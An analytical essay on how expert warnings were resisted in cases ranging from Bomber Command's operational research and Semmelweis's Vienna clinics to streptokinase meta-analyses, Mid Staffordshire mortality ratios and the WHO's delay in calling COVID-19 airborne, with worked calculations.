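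Each step in Cherwell's estimate of the destruction looks reasonable, but multiplied together they give an enormous result. Sir Henry Tizard, the scientist who had chaired the pre-war committee behind Britain's radar defences, objected that industry would not deliver 10,000 bombers in time and that crews would find built-up areas far less often than Cherwell assumed. He could cite Butt's photographs, which Cherwell himself had asked for. Tizard thought the estimate was about five times too high, and Blackett, working separately, thought it was about six times too high. The novelist C. P. Snow, who made the quarrel famous in lectures at Harvard in 1960, said the post-war survey of the damage had shown it to be ten times too high.

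The evidence for the claim about morale was even weaker. Cherwell drew on a study of Hull and Birmingham by the scientists J. D. Bernal and Solly Zuckerman, whose finished report found no evidence of panic in either town. By 1945 Bomber Command had dropped more than 900,000 tons of bombs on all its targets, and American investigators estimated that Allied bombing had made about seven and a half million Germans homeless. German civilians suffered terribly, but they did not force their government to surrender.

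Cherwell's position had some merit. Tizard did not deny that the bombing would do great damage, only that it would be decisive by 1943. In the spring of 1942 Britain had no other means of attacking Germany directly, and its leaders badly wanted to show the Soviet Union that it was doing so. The directive was also already in force, so Cherwell's paper did not create the policy. But the paper supplied a reason to continue it when others in the government wanted to send the bombers elsewhere, so it was a serious matter that its number was several times too high.

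### The turrets

The physicist Freeman Dyson joined Bomber Command's research section in July 1943, at 19. *A Failure of Intelligence* (Dyson, 2006) describes a headquarters that often used its scientists but seldom heard anything unwelcome from them.

Dyson's superior, Reuben Smeed, asked him whether experienced crews survived better than new ones. The two groups might have flown on different raids in different aircraft, so Dyson divided the records by raid and type of bomber. Within each group of records, he worked out how many losses the experienced crews would have suffered if experience made no difference, and subtracted that from their actual losses. He added up the differences and found no benefit from experience. Bomber Command never accepted this result. It had told its crews that things would get better after the first few operations, at a time when only about a quarter of them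 completed a tour of 30.

The finding suggested that most of the lost bombers were shot down in attacks that even a skilled crew could not see coming, in which case the guns were doing little good. German fighters were in fact flying underneath the bombers and firing upwards, but the section learned this too late to respond. Smeed and Dyson wanted to remove two gun turrets from each bomber and reduce the crew from seven to five. They expected the lighter, smoother aircraft to fly 50 miles an hour faster and spend much less time over Germany. Even if just as many bombers had been lost, having two fewer men in each would have reduced deaths by more than a quarter.

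Nobody tested the idea, and there were arguments against it. A gunner who spotted a fighter in time and told the pilot to turn away would have left little trace in the records of lost aircraft. The Command's practice had already moved a little in Dyson's direction, since the Air Ministry's history describes a recommendation to carry 3,000 rounds for the rear guns instead of 10,000. By Dyson's account, Dickins "never had the courage" to press the proposal, and Sir Arthur Harris, who had succeeded Peirse in February 1942, might have listened. Dyson does not say that Harris rejected it.

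### What differed

Dyson attributes the contrast with the Navy to the two men who led the scientists. Blackett was a famous physicist who had served as a naval officer in the First World War, and he could threaten to resign because he had a university post to return to. Dickins was a civil servant whose career depended on Harris's approval. Dyson is probably largely right, although the Air Ministry's history gives a friendlier picture of Harris's relations with his scientists. Harris wrote that fighting a modern war without an operational research section would be "unthinkable", and he kept Dickins as his adviser throughout his time in command. Both accounts could be true if Harris valued advice about how to bomb and nobody at his headquarters advised him on whether to bomb.

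The pattern depended more on what Blackett asked for than on his sponsors, since he had the same reputation and access when he lost the argument about the bombers. Shallower depth-charge settings and larger convoys helped sailors and airmen do the job they already had. Moving heavy bombers to the Atlantic meant telling the Air Staff that the force it had built to defeat Germany was more useful for something else. Dyson recalls that Harris's whole career rested on the belief that bombing could win the war without an invasion.

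The practical burden of a change mattered in some cases. Larger convoys reduced the number of escorts needed, and the new depth setting required only a new fuse, while transferring bombers would have weakened the command that lost them. But removing the turrets would have been cheap compared with building new aircraft. The belief that gallant gunners defended their crewmates, and the scientists' reluctance to challenge it, prevented that change.

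Commanders also corrected mistakes faster at sea, where they could see the results. The Admiralty knew which ships had failed to arrive, and Coastal Command could count its kills with reasonable care. Bomber Command knew its losses every morning but often had little idea what it had achieved. Between November 1943 and March 1944, Harris sent 16 heavy raids against Berlin. Cloud hid the city for weeks at a time, so reconnaissance aircraft could not photograph the results. The Command lost 492 bombers, while industrial production in Berlin went on rising. Harris gave up the campaign only when losses became unsustainable, including 94 of the 795 bombers sent to Nuremberg on one night. The section had recommended tactics to divide and confuse the German fighters, and the Command adopted those, too, only after several raids with heavy losses.

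Scientists also disagreed with one another in these disputes. Cherwell was a physicist with a statistical staff, and his calculation prevailed over Tizard's and Blackett's because of his influence with Churchill. Waters, who is hostile to Cherwell, accuses him of using the same influence to change the Navy's figures. Churchill had ruled that a ship sunk by a U-boat after its convoy's escort had left was not in convoy. Cherwell had such losses counted as convoy losses again, which made escorted ships look less safe and unescorted ones safer than they were. The Naval Staff objected strongly, and by Waters's account the error stayed in the statistics for the rest of the war.

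## Why has medicine been slow to act on mortality statistics?

Unlike Bomber Command, which often did not know what its raids had achieved, a hospital knows how many of its patients die. But some patients are already dying when they arrive, so a count of deaths does not show how many of them better care would have saved. The doctors whose care is in question are best placed to judge that. Doctors and managers have used this uncertainty, sometimes with good reason, to put off acting on death rates.

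### Two clinics in Vienna

In the 1840s the Vienna General Hospital had the largest maternity hospital in the world. From 1840 it trained medical students in one of its two clinics and midwives in the other. The clinics admitted patients on alternate days, with an extra day each week for the doctors' clinic, so nobody sorted the women by how ill they were. The historian Irvine Loudon points out in the James Lind Library's *Ignaz Phillip Semmelweis' studies of death in childbirth* that this arrangement accidentally produced a controlled trial.

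Between 1841 and 1846 nearly ten per cent of the women in the doctors' clinic died, compared with under four per cent in the midwives' clinic. Almost all the deaths in the doctors' clinic were from childbed fever, an infection that follows delivery. If the doctors' clinic had matched the midwives' rate, about 1,200 fewer women would have died. The real gap was probably wider, because in bad months the doctors' clinic sent sick women to other wards, which recorded their deaths. Viennese women knew the clinic's reputation and tried to arrive on days when the midwives' clinic admitted patients.

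Ignaz Semmelweis, a Hungarian doctor, became the assistant in the doctors' clinic in 1846. In March 1847 Jakob Kolletschka, a professor of forensic medicine, died after a student pricked his finger with an autopsy knife. Kolletschka's organs showed the same damage as those of the dead mothers. In *The Etiology, Concept and Prophylaxis of Childbed Fever*, Semmelweis explains his inference that the knife had carried particles from a corpse into Kolletschka's blood, and that doctors and students were carrying the same particles on their hands from the autopsy room to the wards. The student midwives did no autopsies. Hands still smelled after being washed with soap, so he concluded that soap did not remove the particles. From the middle of May 1847 he made everyone in his clinic wash in a chlorine solution before examining patients.

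The table uses the yearly figures that Semmelweis collected.

| Period | Doctors' clinic: deaths / births | Midwives' clinic: deaths / births |
|---|---|---|
| 1841–46 | 1,989 / 20,042 (9.9%) | 691 / 17,791 (3.9%) |
| 1847 (washing from mid-May) | 176 / 3,490 (5.0%) | 32 / 3,306 (1.0%) |
| 1848 | 45 / 3,556 (1.3%) | 43 / 3,219 (1.3%) |
| 1849–53 (Semmelweis left in March 1849) | 527 / 20,489 (2.6%) | 521 / 16,867 (3.1%) |
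| 1854 | 400 / 4,393 (9.1%) | 210 / 3,396 (6.2%) |

The washing did not work perfectly at first. In October 1847 a woman with a discharging cancer of the womb lay in the bed where the rounds began, and the staff washed only with soap after examining her. Eleven of the twelve women then in labour died. Semmelweis concluded that living patients could also be a source of infection and extended the chlorine rule to such examinations.

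### A fall that might have been chance

Semmelweis was a qualified doctor who worked in the clinic and used its own records, so he was hardly an outsider. But he was junior to the professor, Johann Klein, and his explanation implicated Klein directly. Klein had introduced routine autopsies for teaching in 1823, and the death rate had risen from 1.3 per cent in the years before to 5.3 per cent in the ten years after.

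Klein replied that childbed fever had always come and gone. *Why Semmelweis's doctrine was rejected* (Kadar and Croft, 2020) argues that this was the main objection across Europe. Friedrich Wieger, an obstetrician from Strasbourg who had visited Semmelweis, published the clinic's yearly figures in 1849. An editorial in the *Gazette médicale de Paris* accepted that deaths had fallen after the handwashing began, but replied that epidemics of the disease were unpredictable and that something else could have caused the fall.

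This was a reasonable objection. In 1841 alone the clinic's monthly death rate had ranged from below 1 per cent to above 22 per cent. Stang, Standl and Poole (2022), who reanalysed the data in *A twenty-first century perspective on concepts of modern epidemiology*, also found that the rate had dropped to 4.9 per cent in the five months before Semmelweis returned to the clinic in March 1847, when nobody was using chlorine. Semmelweis explained the drop by pointing out that another assistant, Breit, had run the clinic during those months, and that Breit and his students rarely went to autopsies. Semmelweis resumed dissections when he came back, and in April the rate jumped to 18.3 per cent. He wrote that only God knew how many women had died because of him.

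The best evidence against Klein came from the midwives' clinic, since a lull in the epidemic should have helped both clinics. The death rate in the midwives' clinic fell by about half between 1846 and 1848 without chlorine, so part of the improvement in the doctors' clinic probably had another cause. But the death rate in the doctors' clinic was four times as high as in the midwives' clinic in 1846, and by 1848 the two rates were equal. Doctors at the time had no standard method for judging how likely such a change was to happen by chance.

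Semmelweis's supporters presented the evidence badly. His colleague Ferdinand von Hebra announced the discovery in December 1847 by comparing two of the worst months before handwashing began with the average of the months after. Lynøe, Juth and Eriksson (2025), in *The disservice of publishing preliminary results based on a premature hypothesis*, argue that waiting for the 1848 results would have been better. In the first seven months of handwashing, which included the October outbreak, 3.0 per cent of patients died, compared with an apparent 5.6 per cent in the first five months of the year. Klein could attribute that difference to natural variation. The correct figure for the earlier period was 7.8 per cent, but a table had recorded 912 births in February instead of 312.

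Semmelweis did not publish his own full account until 1860, in a book dated 1861. By then he was attacking his critics at length, and few people read the book.

### His successor kept the washing

In *What happened at Vienna's Allgemeines Krankenhaus after Semmelweis's contract as Assistant*, Jadraque and Carter (2017) used the hospital's figures to show that the popular story is mostly wrong in saying that the hospital dismissed Semmelweis, abandoned his method and let the women die again. Carl Braun, who replaced him in 1849, opposed his theory for the rest of his career. Yet between April 1849 and December 1853 the doctors' clinic had only 66 more deaths than it would have had at Semmelweis's average rate. At the 1846 rate, about 2,200 women would have died. Braun wrote that he strictly enforced the chlorine washing, in the midwives' clinic too, and that students who had touched a corpse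 that day should not examine patients.

Braun rejected the claim that childbed fever had only one cause. Semmelweis held that decaying organic matter produced every case, and he eventually defined the disease that way. Most doctors then thought of a disease as a set of symptoms with many possible causes. Braun listed thirty causes of childbed fever and put infection from corpses twenty-eighth, although he spent nearly a third of his discussion on it. The clinic's staff acted on the warning by washing their hands, but the clinic's head still disputed the reason for doing so.

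Semmelweis may have lost his job partly because of his supporters. The clinician Josef Skoda and the pathologist Karl Rokitansky belonged to a younger group who wanted more influence in the medical school, and Jadraque and Carter think they used his success against his professor, Klein. Skoda persuaded the faculty to appoint a commission on the death rates, without Klein as a member. Klein protested, the ministry stopped the commission, and Klein then declined to extend Semmelweis's appointment. This happened around the revolutions of 1848, when a professor loyal to the Habsburgs might have been suspicious of a Hungarian assistant.

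What happened after 1853 is less clear. Semmelweis suspected that Braun and his brother let the students neglect the washing, and the 1854 figures seem to support this. But deaths also rose steeply in the midwives' clinic that year, so something else may have raised deaths in both clinics.

Loudon thinks that Semmelweis had very little effect on practice outside Vienna, and that obstetricians adopted antisepsis in the 1880s from the surgeon Joseph Lister, who had not heard of Semmelweis when he developed his method. Lynøe and colleagues think that many clinics adopted Semmelweis's handwashing without his theory. His results were at least known elsewhere, since *Prophylaxis of Epidemic of Puerperal Fever*, a journal notice of January 1852, called them "overwhelming testimony". Lister's early method also had an advantage that had little to do with evidence. It included spraying the air above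 the wound, which suited doctors who believed that bad air spread disease, and it did not imply that surgeons' hands were to blame. In the 2020 dispute over COVID-19, by contrast, the outsiders argued that the disease spread through the air.

### Adding up the heart-attack trials

In most heart attacks, a clot blocks an artery that supplies the heart muscle. Doctors began testing streptokinase, a drug that dissolves clots, around 1960. They ran dozens of trials, but most were too small to detect a moderate benefit on their own.

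A meta-analysis pools the results of separate trials. Researchers usually convert each trial's result to a common measure, such as the logarithm of the odds ratio (the odds of dying with the treatment divided by the odds without it). They then average the results, weighting each by the inverse of its variance so that large trials count for more. In a cumulative meta-analysis, they add trials in date order and recalculate the average after each one to find out when the evidence became convincing.

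Suppose four trials each give a drug to 200 patients and withhold it from another 200, and each finds 24 deaths with the drug and 32 without. The odds ratio is 0.72, which suggests that the drug helps. But with so few deaths, the 95 per cent confidence interval for a single trial runs from 0.41 to 1.27. That range includes 1, which means no effect, so each team reports an inconclusive result. Pooling two trials narrows the interval to 0.48 to 1.07, and pooling all four narrows it to 0.54 to 0.95. Together the trials give fairly strong evidence of a benefit, although no single team has found a significant one.

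In 1992, Joseph Lau, Elliott Antman and colleagues published a pooled analysis of streptokinase trials in the New England Journal of Medicine. They found that by 1973, eight trials with 2,432 patients had together shown a clear reduction in deaths, with the odds of dying about a quarter lower with the drug. Another 25 trials enrolled 34,542 patients by 1988, which made the estimate more precise but hardly changed it. Around half of those patients did not receive streptokinase.

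In a companion study published in JAMA the same year, Antman and colleagues compared the pooled trial results, year by year, with the advice in textbooks and review articles. Most experts did not recommend clot-dissolving drugs until the second half of the 1980s, about thirteen years after the pooled trials first showed fewer deaths. Meanwhile, many experts kept recommending lidocaine, a drug that steadies the heart's rhythm, as a routine precaution, although the trials had not shown that it saved lives. *Accumulating Research*, a review of cumulative meta-analyses across medicine, found many other cases in which pooling existing trials would have settled a question earlier and spared patients a placebo.

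The cardiologists had reasons to be cautious. Streptokinase can cause serious bleeding, including in the brain. The early trials differed in dose and in how soon after the attack patients received the drug, so it was not obvious that their results could be combined. Until about 1980 many specialists also doubted that clots caused heart attacks. An Italian trial of nearly 12,000 patients in 1986 helped to change their minds, because it recorded enough deaths to be convincing on its own. Pooling small trials can also mislead. In the early 1990s, pooled results suggested that magnesium injections roughly halved deaths after a heart attack, but the ISIS-4 trial (1995), with 58,000 patients, found no benefit. Part of the difference may be because journals are more likely to publish small trials that have striking results.

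Nobody had done the calculation in 1973, so there was no warning to reject. Pooled analyses of these trials began to appear only in the early 1980s. Antman and his 1992 colleagues were not really outsiders either, since he was a cardiologist working with physicians and a statistician. Most of the delay came from the way medicine summarised research. The clinical experts who wrote reviews read the trials one at a time, and research teams had a reason to run their own trials but none to combine everyone else's results.

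### How to compute a hospital's mortality ratio

In the Mid Staffordshire hospital scandal in England, managers had seen their hospital standardised mortality ratio (HSMR). Brian Jarman, an emeritus professor at Imperial College London and a former general practitioner, had developed the measure, which adjusts for how sick each hospital's patients are.

An analyst groups a hospital's patients by features such as age, diagnosis and whether they arrived as an emergency. The analyst then multiplies the number of patients in each group by the national death rate for that group, and adds the results to get the hospital's expected deaths. The hospital's mortality ratio is its observed deaths divided by its expected deaths, times 100. Suppose a hospital treats 6,000 patients whose national death rate is 1 per cent, 3,000 at 5 per cent and 1,000 at 20 per cent. Its expected deaths are 60 + 150 +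 200 = 410. If 492 patients die, its ratio is 120.

A hospital's mortality ratio depends on how clerks code its patients. If 100 of the patients recorded as having a 5 per cent risk of death really belonged in the 20 per cent group, the expected deaths rise to 425 and the ratio falls to 116, although nobody's treatment has changed. To remove the whole excess, the hospital would have to show that clerks had miscoded nearly 550 patients in this way. Coding error is therefore a possible explanation for a high ratio, and a hospital can check for it.

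### Mid Staffordshire

A 2007 guide from Dr Foster, a company that published comparisons of hospitals, gave Mid Staffordshire a three-year mortality ratio of 125, according to Digital Health's *Data blindness*. Jarman's unit also sent monthly alerts about particular diagnoses and operations. He writes in HuffPost's *Is Mid Staffs a Symptom of a Wider Problem in the NHS?* that hospitals could see them online from 2004, and that his unit sent them to chief executives from 2007. Between July 2007 and March 2008, the unit raised four more alerts about Mid Staffordshire, and the regulator, the Healthcare Commission, raised three.

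Jarman (2013) reports that the hospital's board told Monitor, the body deciding whether to grant the hospital more independence, that coding errors caused its high mortality ratio. Staff had ample opportunity to know otherwise, either then or later, since the hospital logged on to view its mortality alerts 847 times. The hospital won its independence in early 2008. Meanwhile, the regional health authority commissioned academics at the University of Birmingham to examine the statistic.

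The Healthcare Commission found problems with the coding, but it also calculated that there was less than a 5 per cent probability that the high death rates were due to chance, according to Full Fact's *How many people died "unnecessarily" at Mid Staffs?* That would be weak evidence by itself, because several of England's 150 or so hospital trusts would reach that threshold by chance. But Full Fact counts 11 alerts before or during the investigation, which the Commission called unprecedented. When its investigators visited the hospital in 2008, they found "shocking" emergency care, and wards where staff had left patients unwashed, unfed and without their medicines, according to Digital Health's *Mid Staffs report demands stats overhaul* (2010).

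Robert Francis, a barrister, led two inquiries into the hospital. The first backed the Commission's findings in 2010. The second, which reported in February 2013, asked why the many bodies that supervised the hospital had not intervened. Francis found that the board had put its finances and targets ahead of patients and had not listened to complaints. He also found that officials had been too ready to look for faults in the mortality data instead of asking about care. He made 290 recommendations. But he did not accept that the ratio could show how many patients had died unnecessarily, and newspaper claims of 400 to 1,200 such deaths went further than his evidence.

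Although Jarman worked in medicine, he was an outsider to the hospital. He had no right to enter its wards, and the company that published his ratios also sold its analyses to hospitals, so managers could question its motives. The patients' families were more clearly outsiders. Julie Bailey, whose mother died in the hospital, founded Cure the NHS, which campaigned until the government agreed to the public inquiry.

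### The case against the ratio

Richard Lilford, one of the Birmingham academics, and the American physician Peter Pronovost made the best-known criticism in their 2010 article *Using hospital mortality rates to judge hospital performance*, whose subtitle calls the practice "a bad idea that just won't go away". According to Time's summary of their argument, the quality of care explains only a small part of the difference in death rates between hospitals, and earlier studies had found little connection between the mortality ratio and other measures of quality. Adjusting for risk can even exaggerate a difference it is supposed to remove. Lilford and Pronovost wanted hospitals to audit what staff do for patients. *Assessing the quality of hospitals*, an editorial published alongside their article, added that many people go to hospital to die because nobody has offered them an alternative. A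 town with few hospice beds could therefore have a high ratio for reasons outside the hospital's control.

There is also a mathematical problem with comparing two hospitals. *Hospital Standardized Mortality Ratio* explains that the ratios are not always comparable, because the method weights each hospital's results by its own mix of patients. Suppose two hospitals both have death rates of 1 per cent among low-risk patients and 30 per cent among high-risk patients, while the national rates are 1 and 20 per cent. A hospital with 9,000 low-risk and 1,000 high-risk patients has 390 deaths against 290 expected, a ratio of 134. The other, with 9,900 low-risk and 100 high-risk patients, has a ratio of 108.

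Changes in coding do sometimes explain a rise in a hospital's mortality ratio. In *A Simple Insightful Approach to Investigating a Hospital Standardised Mortality Ratio*, Mohammed and Stevens (2013) examined a hospital trust in Shropshire whose ratio had risen from 99 to 118 in a year. They plotted observed and expected deaths separately and found that observed deaths had stayed steady while expected deaths had fallen, apparently because staff were recording fewer of their patients' other illnesses.

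*Avoidability of hospital deaths and association with hospital-wide mortality ratios* (Hogan et al., 2015) provided the strongest evidence against the ratio. Reviewers read the case notes of patients who had died in 34 trusts and judged that 3.6 per cent of the deaths were probably avoidable. A ratio ten points higher was associated with an increase of only 0.3 percentage points in that share, which could easily have been due to chance. The association may be weak partly because so few deaths are avoidable. If 3.6 of every 100 deaths are avoidable, a hospital with twice the usual number of avoidable deaths has a ratio of only about 104. For bad care to explain all of Mid Staffordshire's ratio of 127, nearly a quarter of its deaths would have to be avoidable, so either the hospital was extraordinarily dangerous or part of its excess had another cause.

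Bottle, Jarman and Aylin (2011) answered the earlier critics in *Strengths and weaknesses of hospital standardised mortality ratios*. They accepted that the ratio had weaknesses but cited Mid Staffordshire as proof that it could help find hospitals with poor care. One success does not show how many false alarms the ratio produces. Still, the critics' evidence counts mostly against using the ratio to rank hospitals or count needless deaths. It counts less against treating a high ratio as a reason to inspect a hospital, because visiting the wards takes little effort and, at Mid Staffordshire, the neglect was plain to see.

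After the Francis report, the government began using mortality statistics to choose which hospitals to inspect. In 2013, according to the Health Foundation, the NHS medical director, Bruce Keogh, led a review of the trusts with the highest mortality. His teams visited 14 trusts, and 11 of them then went into "special measures", a form of close supervision. *The death of death rates?*, an editorial on the Hogan study, asked whether this had been the best way to find bad hospitals. Keogh's teams did not visit a comparison group of trusts with ordinary mortality ratios, so nobody knows how many of those would have failed the same inspection.

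## Why did the WHO resist the physical case that COVID-19 spreads through the air?

On 28 March 2020 the World Health Organization (WHO) published a graphic, *FACT CHECK* (2020), telling the public that COVID-19 was "NOT airborne". The WHO said that an infected person's coughs, sneezes and speech produced droplets "too heavy to hang in the air", which quickly fell onto floors and surfaces. It advised people to stay a metre apart, disinfect surfaces and wash their hands, and it called the claim that the virus was airborne misinformation.

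Physicists, chemists and engineers who study airborne particles thought the WHO had made an elementary mistake. Their case relied on the speed at which droplets fall, which is settled physics, whereas hospital managers could always dispute a death rate because it does not show why patients died. Even so, the WHO took 21 months to state plainly that the virus was airborne, and in 2026 it was still reviewing its advice on masks for health workers.

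### Why the word mattered

In hospitals, "airborne" is a technical term with practical consequences. The WHO's *Modes of transmission of virus causing COVID-19* (2020), a scientific brief issued the day after the graphic, classified exhaled particles by size. It defined "respiratory droplets" as wider than 5 to 10 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) and described them as infecting people within about a metre. "Droplet nuclei", narrower than 5 micrometres, could float for a long time and travel further, and only these could make a disease airborne.

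A nurse treating a patient with a droplet disease wears a surgical mask. If the disease is airborne, the hospital is supposed to provide a respirator (a tight-fitting mask, such as an N95, that filters out fine particles) and often a special isolation room. Describing COVID-19 as airborne would therefore have raised the question of who should get respirators.

### How long a droplet stays up

A small droplet in still air almost immediately reaches a steady speed, at which the drag of the air balances its weight. Stokes's law gives that speed:

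v = ρgd² / 18μ

Here ρ is the droplet's density, g is the acceleration due to gravity, d is the droplet's diameter and μ is the viscosity of air. The speed rises with the square of the diameter, so a droplet twice as wide falls four times as fast. For water droplets that start 1.5 metres up, roughly at mouth height, the formula gives these times:

| Diameter | Falling speed | Time to reach the floor |
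|---|---|---|
| 5 micrometres | 0.75 mm per second | about 33 minutes |
| 10 micrometres | 3 mm per second | about 8 minutes |
| 30 micrometres | 27 mm per second | about 1 minute |
| 100 micrometres | 300 mm per second | about 5 seconds |

Indoor air also moves, usually at a few centimetres per second or more. At 3 centimetres per second, it travels more than 50 metres in the half hour a 5-micrometre droplet takes to fall, carrying the droplet with it. Droplets also shrink as they dry, so one that leaves the mouth 50 micrometres wide may be a third of that width within seconds and then fall nine times more slowly.

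In 1934, the American engineer William Wells put the boundary between droplets that fall and droplets that stay airborne at about 100 micrometres, because smaller droplets dry out before they land. The WHO's brief therefore put droplets between 5 and 100 micrometres in the wrong category. People nearby can inhale these droplets, and the smaller ones can cross a room.

*How did we get here* (Randall, Ewing and colleagues, 2021) traced the 5-micrometre figure back through the citations in official guidelines. Many guidelines gave no source. Others led back to Wells, whose 1934 papers never mention the figure. It appears to come from research in the 1930s and 1940s on workers' lungs, which suggested that only particles of 1 to 5 micrometres reached the deepest parts. Tuberculosis has to reach the deep lung to infect anyone. In 1962 Wells's collaborators published proof that tuberculosis was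 airborne, and it became the standard example of an airborne disease. Writers of guidelines then seem to have confused the size that reaches the deep lung with the size that floats. Randall and colleagues found no document that openly makes this substitution, so the last step is an inference. But the number was certainly wrong for judging which particles float, and the virus that causes COVID-19 can infect the nose and throat as well as the deep lung.

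### Sixty singers and one formula

Showing that droplets float does not show that they infect people. For that, the aerosol scientists (an aerosol is a cloud of floating particles) relied on outbreaks and on a formula named after Wells and his colleague Richard Riley:

P = 1 − e^(−Iqpt/Q)

P is the chance that a person in the room becomes infected, and I is the number of infectious people present, each of whom gives off q "quanta" of infection per hour. Each of the others breathes p cubic metres of air per hour for t hours, and the room receives Q cubic metres of clean air per hour. The fraction Iqpt/Q is the average number of quanta a person inhales. If the quanta are scattered at random, the chance of inhaling none is e raised to minus that number. One quantum is therefore the dose that infects 63 per cent of the people who receive it.

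On 10 March 2020, 61 members of the Skagit Valley Chorale in Washington State, one of whom had symptoms, rehearsed for two and a half hours. Of the other 60, 52 developed confirmed or probable COVID-19, and two people died. An infection rate of 87 per cent means that each singer inhaled about two quanta, since 1 − e⁻² is roughly 0.87.

The hall held about 810 cubic metres of air. If fresh air, settling and viral decay together were equivalent to replacing that air one and a half times an hour, Q was about 1,200 cubic metres an hour. If each singer also breathed 1.2 cubic metres an hour, or 3 over the rehearsal, the infected singer must have given off about 800 quanta an hour. Shelly Miller, an engineer at the University of Colorado, and her colleagues allowed for the gradual build-up of virus in the hall and estimated 970, give or take 390.

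With the simpler figures, doubling the supply of clean air would have cut the infection rate from 87 to 63 per cent, and quadrupling it would have cut the rate to 39 per cent. A one-hour rehearsal would have infected about 55 per cent. Moving the chairs two metres apart would not have changed the calculated rate, because the formula treats the air as evenly mixed. That assumption fails close to the infected person, where the air is much more contaminated.

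The formula can fit any outbreak, because the user can choose q. The choir calculation therefore shows what airborne spread would require but does not prove that it happened. Local investigators noted that the singers had also sat close together, shared snacks and stacked chairs. In 2023 Axon and colleagues argued in the journal Public Health that many singers had fallen ill too soon after the rehearsal for it to explain every case. A better test is whether similar values of q explain many outbreaks. Bazant and Bush (2021), in *A guideline to limit indoor airborne transmission of COVID-19*, applied a mixed-air model to several outbreaks and got consistent estimates of how infectious the virus was. They proposed limiting the number of people in a room multiplied by the time they spend there, a very different rule from keeping one metre apart.

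### The infection-control specialists' reasons

The WHO's advisers on infection control, mostly hospital doctors, had arguments that did not depend on the 5-micrometre mistake. In the March brief, the WHO cited an analysis that reported no airborne transmission among 75,465 cases in China. A laboratory had found that the virus survived for three hours in floating particles, but it had made them with a high-powered nebuliser and kept them in a rotating drum, conditions very different from those of a cough. Some hospitals had found no trace of the virus in the air of patients' rooms. Others had found its genetic material, but that did not mean the virus could still infect anyone.

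The pattern of spread also looked like that of a droplet disease. Early in the pandemic, an infected person passed the virus to two or three others on average, compared with 12 to 18 for measles. Most of those infected had been close to a patient, and most people who shared a room with a patient did not catch it. Doctors in Singapore reported that none of 41 health workers caught the virus after spending at least ten minutes near a patient during procedures that release aerosols, although most wore only surgical masks.

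The aerosol scientists had good answers to much of this. Exhaled air is most concentrated near the person exhaling, so an airborne disease should also spread most easily at close range. Julian Tang, a virologist in Leicester, compared it in KFF Health News to cigarette smoke, which smells strongest beside the smoker but gradually fills the room. Contact tracers mostly looked for people who had been close to a patient, so they could not tell airborne spread from droplet spread. Tuberculosis of the lungs spreads only through the air and is less contagious than COVID-19, so modest contagiousness is little evidence against airborne spread. People also differ enormously in how much virus they exhale, which explains why one singer could infect 52 others while most patients infected hardly anyone.

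In March 2020 the evidence justified uncertainty, but the WHO told the public that the matter was settled.

### The letter and the retreat

Lidia Morawska, a physicist in Brisbane, had advised the WHO on air quality for years but was an outsider to its infection-control experts. In early April 2020, she and 35 colleagues urged the WHO to take airborne spread seriously. The WHO promptly arranged a meeting, but its advice did not change. Some participants told The New York Times that advocates of handwashing dominated the discussion. According to Randall and colleagues, the WHO's infection-control committee had several experts on handwashing and none on airborne transmission.

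In July, Morawska and Donald Milton, an expert on occupational health at the University of Maryland, published an open letter supported by 239 scientists. They called for more fresh air in public buildings, air filters and ultraviolet lamps, and less crowding, but did not include respirators for all health workers. The WHO issued a new scientific brief the same week.

Jimenez, Marr and colleagues (2022) dated most of the later steps, up to the end of 2021, in *What were the historical reasons for the resistance to recognizing airborne transmission*.

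| Date | The WHO's position |
|---|---|
| March 2020 | Not airborne, except perhaps during procedures such as putting a tube into a patient's windpipe |
| June 2020 | Members of the public should wear masks in some settings |
| 9 July 2020 | Airborne spread is possible outside those procedures, but unlikely |
| November 2020 | Ventilation helps, with no explanation of the change |
| 30 April 2021 | Aerosols are an important route; the word "airborne" does not appear |
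| December 2021 | One web page describes the virus as airborne at short and long range |
| April 2024 | New terminology drops the size boundary |

Around April 2021, a senior WHO official admitted to an interviewer that the WHO was promoting ventilation because the virus could be airborne, but avoided the word "airborne". None of these changes came with a campaign to correct the original message. Meanwhile, schools spent heavily on plastic screens, which stop large drops but can worsen airborne spread by obstructing ventilation.

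The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was hardly quicker to tell the public about airborne spread. In September 2020 it acknowledged this spread on its website, but removed the statement three days later. It accepted the importance of inhaled aerosols in May 2021.

### Explanations for the delay

Jimenez and colleagues blame a century-old habit of doubting airborne transmission. For most of history, people believed that foul air caused disease. Charles Chapin, the health officer of Providence, Rhode Island, argued in an influential 1910 book that germs spread mainly by contact and by spray at close range. He complained that it was impossible to teach people to avoid contact while they feared the air, and he recommended discarding airborne infection as a working hypothesis. Later researchers interpreted new evidence the same way. When the US military reduced crowding in barracks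 and illness fell, they took this as support for droplet transmission, although more space also dilutes airborne germs. Doctors did not widely accept that measles and chickenpox are airborne until the 1980s.

This history persuasively explains why droplets were the default assumption, but many of the people who wrote it had taken part in the dispute, and it repeats the popular story of Semmelweis's defeat in Vienna. It also doesn't explain why the WHO differed from the CDC and its European counterpart. Both had inherited the same ideas, but by March 2020 they recommended airborne precautions for anyone caring for COVID-19 patients, as the WHO acknowledged in a brief. They accepted surgical masks where respirators were in short supply.

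Another explanation concerns what counts as evidence. *Orthodoxy, illusio, and playing the scientific game* (Greenhalgh, Ozbilgin and Contandriopoulos, 2021) studied public documents from the WHO, Britain, Canada and Japan. It found that hospital doctors dominated the advisory bodies, while engineers and chemists had almost no seats. The doctors were committed to evidence-based medicine, which ranks clinical trials above reasoning from mechanisms, so they treated the engineers' and chemists' findings as weak.

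Airborne transmission also had to meet a higher standard of proof than droplet transmission. To prove that tuberculosis was airborne, researchers had piped air from a hospital ward to 150 guinea pigs for two years. About three a month became infected, while animals that received air treated with ultraviolet light stayed healthy. No one had demanded a similar experiment for droplets. The WHO later commissioned a review of airborne COVID-19 that considered only whether scientists had found live virus in air samples. According to Jimenez and colleagues, tuberculosis, measles and chickenpox would not count as airborne by that test either.

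The doctors' preference for trials was still defensible, because a measure that works in theory can fail on a ward. In 2022 Mark Loeb, John Conly and colleagues published a trial in which 1,009 health workers in four countries wore either surgical masks or N95s while caring for COVID-19 patients. About 10.5 per cent of those in surgical masks caught the disease, compared with 9.3 per cent in N95s. The result was compatible with a risk anywhere from 23 per cent lower to 69 per cent higher with surgical masks. Many workers could also have caught the virus at home or in the canteen, so the trial is weak evidence about how the virus travels. But someone who trusted trials above all might look at this result and see no urgent need for respirators.

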